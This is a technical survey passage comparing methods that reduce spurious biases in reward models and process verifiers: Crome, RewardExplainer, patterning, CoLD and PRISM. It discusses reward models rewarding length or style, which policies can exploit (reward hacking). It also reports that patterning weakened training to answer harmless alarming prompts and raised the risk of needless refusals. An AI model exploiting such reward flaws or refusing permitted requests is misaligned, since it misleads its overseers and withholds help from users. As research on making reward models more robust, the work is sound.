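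The policy results are harder to explain because they look better than the audit, which is unusual. PPO with the retrained reward model gave a length-controlled win rate of 37.18%, compared with 18.97% for the uncorrected model. The raw win rate also rose, from 28.45% to 32.55%, while answers became 45% shorter. Shorter answers alone don't explain these gains, because the ODIN policy wrote answers of similar length and won only 11.34% of its comparisons, although Kim and colleagues ran PPO for ODIN with different software and settings. The retrained model may have learned to tell good from bad among this policy's own responses, which RewardBench does not sample.

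### Improving or damaging one quality at a time

Kim and colleagues target length, but Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, doesn't need a list of spurious features. A language model names the qualities that should decide a given comparison, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The improved answer is labeled better than the original, and the damaged one is labeled worse. To teach the reward model what to ignore, Crome also moves pairs of answers to an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties, much like RRM's ties. An invented example shows both kinds of pairs.

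| Kind of pair | Prompt | Responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged accuracy | Why is the sky blue? | "Air scatters blue light more than red" and "Air scatters red light more than blue" | The original wins |
| Unrelated prompt | How do I reset my router? | The same two answers | Tie |

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores. With the sign that the stated aim requires, the loss is

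$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{decided}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ in decided pairs is the winner's lead and $\lambda$ is 1. The tie term is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over both possible verdicts. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and a gap of two points raises it to 1.13.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriting model. The RewardBench results are for models built on Gemma-2-9B that read both responses at once.

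| Reward model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Crome | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

RRM's drop in safety fits Liu and colleagues' warning about unsafe winners, though its safety accuracy rose in four of the six configurations. Crome's advantage on Chat Hard is less stable than it appears in the table, since RRM did better there in three of the six configurations.

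reWordBench tests bias more directly by applying 23 kinds of edit that should not change the verdict, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Crome ranked pairs more accurately than RRM under most of these edits. However, the edits still lowered Crome's accuracy by about 20%, compared with about 22% for RRM, so a good deal of bias remains.

Crome without ties did worse than every version with them. Ties on unrelated prompts gave the best RewardBench accuracy. The best reWordBench results came from ties between a chosen answer and a rejected answer that the rewriting model had changed until its content matched the chosen one. Both answers stay on topic, so a reward model can't satisfy these ties by giving all off-topic text the same score.

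Srivastava and colleagues also used Crome for best-of-N selection. This produced fewer harmful answers than selecting with the ordinary model or RRM, and the gap widened as N grew. They describe the refusal rate on harmless prompts as similar, so it may have been slightly higher with Crome. A higher rate would be a form of overcorrection, since the reward model would be penalising helpful answers that only resemble unsafe ones.

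### Finding the bias before building the pairs

Crome avoids naming spurious features, while *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to discover them. It trains a language model, the explainer, to read two responses scored by a reward model and propose behaviours that might explain the difference in score. A rewriting model adds each behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Proposals that pass become preferred examples for training the explainer with DPO. Even after that training, fewer than half of the proposals passed.

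A behaviour counts as a possible bias if it passes in a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. He et al. used 50 pairs to find six possible biases in RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the topic, assertive wording and stating numerical uncertainty. GPT-4o then rewrites rejected responses to include each behaviour and leaves the chosen responses unchanged. A second GPT-4o call keeps a pair only if the chosen response is still better and lacks the behaviour. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of about 3,000 pairs met these conditions and a length limit.

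In one example, a user asks what performance to expect from a model with an expected accuracy of 70% and run-to-run variation of two points.

| Version | Response |
|---|---|
| Original | "You can expect around 70% accuracy" |
| With numerical uncertainty | "You can expect around 70% accuracy, with roughly 80–90% confidence" |

The added confidence figure has no basis in the prompt, so the rewrite should lose. But the best answer would give the range from 68% to 72%, which also states numerical uncertainty, and the filter would probably discard a pair with that answer as the chosen response. The behaviour therefore appears only in the rejected responses of the targeted pairs, and training on them teaches the model to penalise it, although the aim was to make the model indifferent to it. In the formula at the start of this section, $p$ is 0 and the ideal penalty is infinite, so only the short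 training run and an equal number of ordinary pairs limit the penalty.

He and colleagues compared the result with a control trained on the same number of pairs, all ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
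| FsfairX | Ordinary pairs | 74.8% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| FsfairX | Targeted pairs | 77.8% | 70.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral | None | 70.2% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| RM-Mistral | Ordinary pairs | 76.2% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| RM-Mistral | Targeted pairs | 78.7% | 74.5% | 62.2% |
| Skywork-V2 | None | 76.9% | 75.8% | 70.7% |
| Skywork-V2 | Ordinary pairs | 77.6% | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| Skywork-V2 | Targeted pairs | 78.0% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

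The control shows that ordinary pairs alone account for 60% to 70% of the gain on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs added more than four points for the two older reward models and almost nothing for Skywork-V2, the strongest of the three. Skywork-V2's resistance to sycophancy fell from 79.5% to 77.1%, but the control fell further, so the targeted pairs did not cause the drop. One could test for overcorrection by adding the same behaviours to the chosen responses and checking whether the reward model now rejects them. He et al. did not run that test or train a policy.

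### Whether a rewrite can change one feature alone

Every method here except balancing and borrowing assumes that a language model can edit one feature without changing the rest of the response. Srivastava and colleagues themselves doubt this, noting that a clearer answer may also become longer and that a change of style can alter the content. Their theorem that Crome's pairs recover the true causes of quality, even among many spurious features, assumes that changes in quality never alter the spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues add that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are causes, so the causal graph is also an assumption.

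Kim and colleagues' examples show that the rewrites change more than they are meant to. In the lengthened response above, "You're right" became "You're absolutely right", which is more agreeable and more confident as well as longer. Another same-content rewrite turned the paragraph into a casual bulleted list. One rewrite meant to have worse content at equal length added the titles of two hit songs. Many readers would call that an improvement, but the training data label the rewrite as the losing response.

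Kim and colleagues' filter for bad rewrites could hardly have caught these. They trained a classifier on the rewrites themselves, labeling everything written under the first set of instructions "same meaning" and everything written under the second "different meaning". The classifier therefore learned which set of instructions had produced a rewrite. It then passed about 99% of the pairs, most of which it had already seen in training.

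He and colleagues separately measured rewrite quality on the edits they use to test explanations. Two LLM judges rated these edits between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10 on average, where 10 means a minimal edit that changes only the intended behaviour. Random edits scored between 1.8 and 4.2. One judge was the model that wrote the edits, but the other agreed with it closely.

High ratings do not guarantee that an edit changes only the intended attribute. In one example, the prompt is a question about why cattle can fly, and the intended change is to answer directly before giving context. The original response was muddled and implied that cattle have wings. The rewrite began with "No—cattle cannot fly", and the reward model's score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit made the answer more direct, but it also supplied a clear correct answer that the original lacked, which may have contributed to the higher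 score.

If an edit changes two features together, training on it can replace one bias with another. Suppose every lengthened rewrite is also more agreeable, and each original and its rewrite are labeled a tie. A reward model can fit these labels by ignoring both features, or by adding half a point for the extra length and subtracting half a point for the agreeable tone. In the second case, it would reward text that is long and blunt.

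The rewriting model can also leave traces of its own style in the training pairs. In more than half of Kim and colleagues' pairs, an original response is preferred to GPT-4o-mini's rewrite of it, and in RewardExplainer's targeted pairs the rejected response is always text that GPT-4o has edited. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by penalising the rewriter's style. This risk is realistic because Fein and colleagues found that scores already depend on resemblance to particular language models. Crome is less exposed because its rewrites are preferred when they improve an answer and rejected when they damage one.

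Work on measuring bias offers a partial remedy. He and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Reber and colleagues that rewrites each response twice, for example by removing a feature and then putting it back. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of comparing one with the original, cancels much of the effect of the rewriter's style because both texts share it. None of the methods here builds its training pairs this way. Double rewriting would not help with the example of cattle that cannot fly, where the intended and unintended changes are in the same sentence.

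## Patterning: reweighting the preference data

Patterning keeps the preference pairs a developer already has and changes only how much each one counts in the loss. Length balancing starts from a rule about which pairs to drop. With patterning, the developer instead states how the model's losses on a benchmark should change, then calculates which pairs should count for more or less. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, introduced the idea and tried it on small models, including transformers that classify strings of brackets. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied it to the style bias of a reward model with 9 billion parameters. (They are not the group behind Causal Reward Modeling.)

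### What a susceptibility measures

One way to measure a preference pair's effect is to retrain the reward model with that pair weighted slightly more. Doing this for all 74,508 pairs would take a separate training run for each. Wang and colleagues instead estimate all the effects from random variation around a single trained model.

They start from the trained weights $w^*$ and sample nearby weights that still fit the training data. The probability of each sample is

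$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big),$$

where $L_n$ is the average Bradley-Terry loss over the $n$ training pairs. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely a sample has to fit the data, and $\gamma$ keeps it close to $w^*$. To draw samples, they take ordinary training steps and add random noise to each one. This gave them 400 variants of the reward model.

Suppose we raise the weight of one pair slightly, to $1+\varepsilon$. Before rescaling, this multiplies the probability of each variant by $e^{-\beta\varepsilon\ell_j(w)}$, where $\ell_j$ is the loss on that pair. Variants that fit the pair badly become less likely. If they also tend to have a high loss on RM-Bench's Hard split, the average Hard loss falls. For small $\varepsilon$, the average of any quantity $\phi$ changes by $-\beta\varepsilon\,\text{Cov}[\phi,\ell_j]$.

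Physicists use the same relation to predict a magnet's response to a field from its random fluctuations, and they call the response a susceptibility. *Structural Inference* (2025) carried the concept over to neural networks. The susceptibility of $\phi$ to pair $j$ is

$$\hat\chi_j(\phi) = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j - L_n\big].$$

Subtracting $L_n$ accounts for the weight that the other pairs lose when pair $j$ gains weight. If the susceptibility is negative, giving pair $j$ more weight should lower $\phi$. Here the $\phi$'s are the reward model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits.

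The case for averaging over variants comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many different weights compute the same function. According to this theory, how the loss varies around a solution reflects how the network works internally. The method also assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions with high probability under $p(w)$. Wang and Murfet describe this as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence.

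### From susceptibilities to weights

Let $\hat\chi$ be the table of susceptibilities, with one row per benchmark loss and one column per pair, and let $d\mu$ be the list of desired changes in those losses. The weight of pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The pseudo-inverse $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ finds the smallest set of weight changes (by sum of squares) that would produce the desired changes if the response were linear.

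A made-up example has three pairs and four variants of the reward model. The longer response won pair A, the shorter one won pair B, and the two responses in pair C have the same length.

| Variant | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Easy loss | Hard loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

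Variants 3 and 4 rely more on length, so they fit A better and B worse. The next table gives the susceptibilities and the weights for a target that raises the Easy loss and lowers the Hard loss by equal amounts, $d\mu = (1,-1)$.

| Pair | Susceptibility of Easy | Susceptibility of Hard | Weight at α = 0.01 | Weight at α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.0067 | 0.0133 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.0133 | −0.0067 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
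| C | −0.0067 | −0.0067 | 1 | 1 |

Giving C more weight would lower both losses, but its weight stays at 1 because the target is only the gap between Easy and Hard. For the same reason, patterning can reduce the weight of useful data. One large part of the Skywork dataset pairs answers from an instruction-tuned model with much worse text from a base model. These pairs lowered the loss on most parts of RM-Bench, but they helped more on Easy than on Hard, so patterning reduced their weight.

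The reward model then trains from the start on the weighted loss

$$\frac{\sum_j \rho_j\,\ell_j(w)}{\sum_j \rho_j}.$$

A strong setting makes some weights negative, such as pair A's in the last column. Wang and colleagues handle such a pair by swapping its chosen and rejected responses and dropping the weight's minus sign. When the model already ranks the pair correctly, the swap produces a larger gradient than the negative weight would. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the gradient is 7.4 times as large.

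### Results on Gemma and Llama

After trying a range of targets and strengths, Wang and colleagues chose $(2,-1,-2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard as the main target, with $\alpha = 250$. They trained Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork pairs with and without the weights, using five random seeds. A finer target used 15 losses, one for each of the three splits in chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt. RewardBench 2 is a separate general test of reward models.

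| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Weighted, 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Weighted, 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the three-loss target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 ± 1.2 points (mean and standard error) and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so overall accuracy barely changed. The gap between the two shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Normal, where both responses have the same style, fell by 1.5 points, so the model became less dependent on style without getting better at recognising correct answers.

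The weights do more than penalise length, since their correlation with how many more words the chosen response had than the rejected one was only −0.23. When Wang and colleagues set the weights from length alone, at a similar scale, Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, clearly reversing the bias. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning in the same single-run comparison. They did not tune the strength of the length-only weighting, so a weaker version might have done better. Formatting seems to have had little separate influence on the weights, since its correlation with them nearly vanished among pairs of similar length.

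The weights from Gemma 2 9B also worked on other Gemma models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for the three-loss target.

| Retrained model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 ± 1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 ± 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 ± 0.8 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 ± 1.6 | −0.6 |

The gain on Llama is less than two standard errors, so it could be noise. Transfer within the Gemma family matters because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. By contrast, SteerRM, Sun and colleagues' method, requires no retraining.

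### The collapse on harmless requests

RM-Bench's safety domain has 284 harmful prompts, which the model should refuse, and 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For the harmless prompts, the correct response answers and the wrong one refuses. Patterning with the three-loss target greatly reduced accuracy on these prompts.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
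|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
| Weighted, 3 losses | 52.2% | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Weighted, with 2,112 pairs reset to 1 | 83.0% | 87.7% | 92.8% |

On the Easy split, the helpful answer has a more elaborate style than the refusal. Accuracy on this split fell by 44.1 points, to about chance.

This was hard to see in the overall score because Easy comparisons for harmless prompts make up only 3% of it. Harmless prompts are 36% of the safety domain, safety is one of four equally weighted domains, and Easy is one of three splits. A 44-point fall in accuracy on these comparisons therefore lowers the overall score by 1.3 points. Across all three splits, the harmless prompts lowered the overall score by 1.4 points, while chat, where Hard accuracy rose by 36 points, raised it by 1.0. The target also included a fall in Easy accuracy, so even a lower Easy average was little sign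 of a problem.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues searched the training data for pairs with the same structure. They found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was a non-refusal more than twice as long. In one, a user writing a survival story asks how the characters could quietly put out a campfire. The chosen response has them smother it with dirt and wet leaves, and the rejected one declines to help. About 93% of these pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and nearly all of those had harmless prompts.

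A reward model can learn from such pairs that an answer is better than a needless refusal. Patterning gave them an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset, and swapped the labels of 27% of them, which trained the reward model to prefer the needless refusal in those pairs. Pairs in which only the chosen response was a refusal kept an average weight of 0.96. Patterning therefore weakened the training to answer but barely changed the training to refuse.

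Length explains about 60% of this reduction. Other pairs in which the chosen response was more than twice as long as the rejected one, but the rejected response was not a refusal, had an average weight of 0.56. The rest of the reduction is specific to refusals. The three-loss target averages all Easy comparisons together, so it cannot distinguish a pair that lowers the Easy loss by promoting length from one that lowers it by promoting answers to harmless questions.

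Wang and colleagues then reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained with five seeds. The fall in Easy accuracy on harmless prompts shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, which confirms that suppressing these pairs had caused most of it. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, slightly more than before, so suppressing the pairs had contributed nothing measurable to the de-biasing. The drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4 points.

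### Lost information or a new bias

The ablation suggests that most of the damage came from lost information. Resetting the weights of the 2,112 pairs raised accuracy on the harmless prompts in all three splits, by 30.8, 12.3 and 3.7 points. If the reward model had learned only a preference for length from those pairs, the reset would have raised Easy accuracy but lowered Hard accuracy.

A reversed length bias explains much of what was left. After the reset, the reward model was still more accurate on the harmless prompts when the correct answer had the plainer style (92.8% on Hard, compared with 83.0% on Easy).

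The side effect is better described as overcorrection, mostly through lost information, than as a shift to a new bias, such as a general preference for refusals. A preference for refusals would have lowered Hard accuracy on the harmless prompts, where a plainer answer competes with a more elaborate refusal, but that accuracy rose from 74.9% to 89.1%. It should also have helped on the harmful prompts, but Easy accuracy there fell from 99.1% to 92.8%.

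The 15-loss target, which treats the harmless prompts separately, nearly eliminated the problem on RM-Bench. On those prompts, Easy accuracy fell by only 1.7 points and Hard accuracy rose by 9.8. But the drop on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 points to 4.3, and the share of training pairs with swapped labels rose from 5% to 18%. The more detailed target may have fitted the weights more closely to RM-Bench at the expense of other prompts.

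### How far the results can be trusted

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to score the result. The reward model never trained on the benchmark's responses, so it could not memorise them, but they calculated the weights using losses on all 1,327 prompts. The gain on Hard therefore shows that patterning can change the losses it targets, but it is weaker evidence that the model would resist length bias on other prompts. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check, because they consulted it when choosing the target and strength. Edited pairs from a separate source, such as the verbose mathematics answers of Fein and colleagues, would be a better test of whether the bias had gone.

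The linear formula also holds only for small changes, and the weights at the main setting went well beyond that range, with a standard deviation of 0.56. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) warn that the pseudo-inverse also magnifies errors in estimates of weak responses. If a response has a true strength of 0.10 but is estimated at 0.05, the calculated correction doubles. They recommend damping weak responses, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

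*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a related concern, that the susceptibility framework does not test whether a response is reproducible in continued training. Retraining with five seeds partly addresses this, since the gain on Hard appeared consistently in the Gemma models. But Wang and colleagues calculated the weights only once, so the standard errors do not include error in the susceptibilities.

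The experiment did not include policy training or best-of-N selection, and its tests did not measure confidence or sycophancy. The collapse on harmless requests is a reason to test a policy. With the three-loss target, an elaborate answer to an alarming but harmless question beat a plainer refusal only 52% of the time, so a policy would have little incentive to prefer the answer. It might learn to refuse such questions, or to answer them briefly, since plainer answers still beat more elaborate refusals 89% of the time.

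## CoLD and PRISM: verifiers that score the steps of a solution

A process reward model usually learns from labels that mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, whereas preference data records only which of two responses an annotator liked better. The model's biases therefore arise differently and are easier to check. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, try to stop long steps from scoring higher than short ones with the same content. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, introduce PRISM, a method meant to stop plausible but wrong steps from passing as correct.

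### Where step labels come from

Human annotators labelled PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 steps from solutions to competition mathematics problems. Human labelling is expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo estimation instead. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many completions reach the known answer. *SCAN* (2025) describes a hard-label rule that counts a step as correct if at least one completion succeeds. A soft label is the share of completions that succeed. Developers can also ask an LLM judge to check each step.

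Monte Carlo labelling can mark wrong steps as correct and correct steps as wrong. Suppose a step is labelled "correct" if at least one of eight completions from it succeeds, and each completion has a 10% chance of success. The step then has a 57% chance of being labelled "correct", even if it is wrong and the model only sometimes repairs the mistake. A correct step followed by a hard remainder of the problem could have the same success rate, and would be labelled "wrong" 43% of the time. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes both errors to the labels' dependence on the model that generates the completions. According to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), steps labelled correct on very few successes behave in training like wrong steps with flipped labels.

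The source of the labels matters a great deal. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained verifiers on four sets of labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. These are the results on olympiad problems:

| Labels | Training solutions | First error found | Correct solutions passed |
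|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd dataset) | 440,000 | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Monte Carlo (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The verifier trained on human labels performed best and used the least data, but it still failed to locate the error in almost two-thirds of the faulty solutions.

### Length bias in single steps

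To show that verifiers favour long steps, Zheng and colleagues lengthened steps by duplicating them or having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them more wordily. The longer versions tended to score higher, and in a manual check of 300 rewrites, 95.3% kept the original meaning. The bias may not be universal, since *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that edits that preserved meaning barely changed the scores from two process reward models. Still, step length varies enough to leave room for padding. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports a standard deviation in length of 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions.

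Zheng and colleagues suggest that the training labels themselves favour verbosity. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) reports figures for 594,690 steps from PRM800K that show little sign of this. Annotators marked 90.4% of steps under 50 characters as correct, and 92.1% of those between 200 and 500 characters. A verifier given only a step's length would minimise its loss by scoring the first group 0.904 and the second 0.921. The labels could therefore explain a small preference for longer steps, but most of a large preference would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the language model the verifier was built on.

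### CoLD's causal graph and training objective

In CoLD's causal graph, a step determines both its length $L$ and its correctness $C$. Both of these influence the verifier's score $P$, as does noise such as fluency. Only the influence of correctness is wanted. To isolate it, one would subtract the score that the step would get from its length alone:

$$P(C=c,\,L=\ell) - P(C=c^*,\,L=\ell),$$

where $c^*$ means that the correctness signal has been removed. Nobody can observe a step that has a length but no content, so CoLD estimates the second term with a bias estimator, a language model with half a billion parameters. Before the estimator reads a step, random noise shifts the number that identifies each token by up to five places in the vocabulary. This garbles the words but leaves their count unchanged, much like the noise that Shen and colleagues added for their small expert.

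The main verifier $r_\theta$ has 7 billion parameters and gives scores between 0 and 1. It trains jointly with the estimator $b_\phi$ on the product

$$\hat r(x) = r_\theta(x)\,\sigma\big(b_\phi(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the step with noise. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_r\,\rho(r_\theta,\ell)^2 - \lambda_b\,\rho(b_\phi,\ell)^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy between $\sigma(\hat r)$ and the correctness label. The other terms push the verifier's correlation with length towards zero and the estimator's away from zero, as ODIN does with its two heads. Cross-entropy compares every score with a fixed label, so shifting all the scores for one problem changes the loss, which it would not do in a Bradley-Terry model. This makes it harder for the verifier to keep a length preference within problems while its correlation with length,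 pooled across problems, is zero.

When the verifier is in use, CoLD changes the formula to

$$r^*(x) = \big(r_\theta(x) - c\big)\,\sigma\big(b_\phi(\tilde x)\big) - \alpha\,\ell(x).$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the learned correction, and $\alpha$ is an explicit penalty per token.

### A padded step before and after correction

One of CoLD's example solutions converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. One step computes $r = \sqrt{0^2+3^2} = 3$, and the padded version states this twice. The numbers below are invented, but the estimates are similar in size to those in the paper's case study. The penalty is $\alpha = 0.0001$, as in the main experiments.

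| Version | Tokens | Original score | Estimate, $\sigma(b)$ | Corrected, $c = 1.1$ | Corrected, $c = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated once | 25 | 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.0865 | 0.0255 |
| Stated twice | 50 | 0.86 | 0.33 | −0.0842 | 0.0478 |

The padded version starts with a lead of 0.06. Multiplying scores by about 0.3 shrinks every gap, so that lead becomes about 0.018 on the new scale. At $c = 1.1$ it falls to 0.002, nearly a tie. At $c = 0.7$ it grows to 0.022, because $r_\theta - c$ is now positive and a higher estimate raises the score. Zheng and colleagues recommend a value of around 1.1, but one of their three solvers was most accurate at 0.7. With that setting, the learned correction can reward length in any step that the verifier scores above 0.7.

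Zheng and colleagues plotted the scores of original and lengthened steps before and after correction. The two distributions were much closer together afterward. But matching distributions don't prove that each step scores the same as its padded copy. The average score difference within pairs would have been a more direct measure.

### Solution selection with CoLD

In the main test, best-of-16, the verifier picks the solution whose lowest-scoring step scores highest. The 16 candidates for each problem are eight solutions and a lengthened copy of each. The table gives the accuracy and average length of the chosen solutions.

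| Solver | Verifier | MATH500 | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Uncorrected | 44.8%, 556 | 71.0%, 325 |
| Llama-3-70B | CoLD | 49.2%, 313 | 73.8%, 203 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Uncorrected | 37.0%, 555 | 59.5%, 336 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | CoLD | 37.2%, 376 | 61.4%, 239 |
| MuggleMath-13B | Uncorrected | 30.4%, 411 | 59.1%, 288 |
| MuggleMath-13B | CoLD | 31.4%, 309 | 60.3%, 243 |

The pool exaggerates the savings in length because it includes padded copies of solutions, which an ordinary pool does not. A padded copy normally has the same final answer as the original, so a verifier that picks the original shortens the output without lowering accuracy. The accuracy gains are more informative because they must come from choosing between different solutions. Accuracy also rose with stronger solvers on MATH500, from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

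Removing components one at a time gave these results for Llama-3-70B on MATH500:

| Components | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, estimator and penalty | 49.2% | 313 |
| Joint training and estimator | 48.2% | 495 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0% | 370 |
| Estimator only | 44.8% | 525 |
| Penalty only | 44.8% | 495 |
| None | 44.8% | 556 |

The paper's ablation table gives 43.2% for the penalty alone, but the average beside it and the main results both imply 44.8%. Neither the estimator nor the penalty improved accuracy by itself. The penalty accounts for most of the shortening in the full method, even though it lowers the score of a 100-token step by only 0.01 points. That difference would be enough to break near-ties between a step and its copy.

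A stronger penalty makes the verifier reject good solutions because they are long. At $\alpha = 0.01$, accuracy for Llama-3-70B fell to 42.4%, below its accuracy with the uncorrected verifier. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it fell to 38.8%. A 100-token step then loses 10 points, while the verifier's own score can vary by at most one, so the penalized score depends almost entirely on length. Accuracy also sometimes fell at ordinary settings. Adding the estimator and penalty to EurusPRM, an existing verifier, lowered accuracy on MetaMath-Mistral's solutions from 43.2% to 42.0% on MATH500 and from 65.4% to 64.8% on GSM-Plus.

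Zheng and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using the verifier ReasonFlux-PRM with and without CoLD. They report that CoLD led to higher accuracy and shorter answers on MATH500, but they show this in a chart without exact figures. They did not track confidence or other features of the policy's writing.

### More errors found, more correct solutions rejected

The CoLD paper gives no separate rates for wrong steps accepted and correct steps rejected, but its ProcessBench results nearly determine them. On MATH problems, the CoLD verifier had an overall accuracy of 67.3% and an F1 of 67.7, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. About 59% of the solutions are faulty, so these scores imply that the verifier passed between 70% and 80% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 58% to 66% of the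 faulty ones.

Zhang and colleagues' verifier trained on PRM800K, which has the same base model as CoLD but no length correction, passed 90% of correct solutions and found 48% of errors. CoLD's higher F1 therefore came with more rejections of correct work. For olympiad problems, the same calculation gives CoLD a pass rate of 63% to 72%, compared with 87% for Zhang and colleagues' verifier. Differences in the acceptance threshold or training settings could explain part of the gap, so the comparison doesn't prove that the length correction caused the extra rejections.

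### How rare errors let wrong steps pass

PRISM addresses false positives, which are wrong steps that a verifier accepts. Agrawal and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025). It accepted 69.3% of wrong steps but rejected only 4.3% of correct ones (false negatives).

Agrawal and colleagues blame an imbalance in the labels. By their count, 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, though only 14.2% of whole solutions are. One bad step makes a solution wrong, and many good steps may come before it. For a step with score $s$ and label $y$ (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), the usual cross-entropy loss is

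$$-y\log s - (1-y)\log(1-s).$$

If some steps look alike to the verifier, the loss is lowest when their score equals the share of them that are correct. Suppose a verifier can sort 1,000 steps into only three kinds:

| Appearance | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Best score | Best score if half of all steps were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 512 | 81 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Slightly odd | 183 | 135 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
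| Clearly flawed | 36 | 53 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Wrong steps are twice as likely as correct ones to look slightly odd, but correct steps are so much more common that a slightly odd step is still more likely to be correct than wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts 216 of the 269 wrong steps (80%) and rejects 36 of the 731 correct ones (5%). Training on balanced data would bring both error rates to 30% but raise the total number of errors from 252 to 300.

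Balancing the data doesn't help the verifier tell the steps apart. The three kinds of step rank in the same order in both columns of scores, so scoring each solution by its lowest step score would lead best-of-N to choose the same one. Weighting the rarer label more heavily has a similar effect. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) gave triple weight to the wrong steps, which made up 26% of its training steps.

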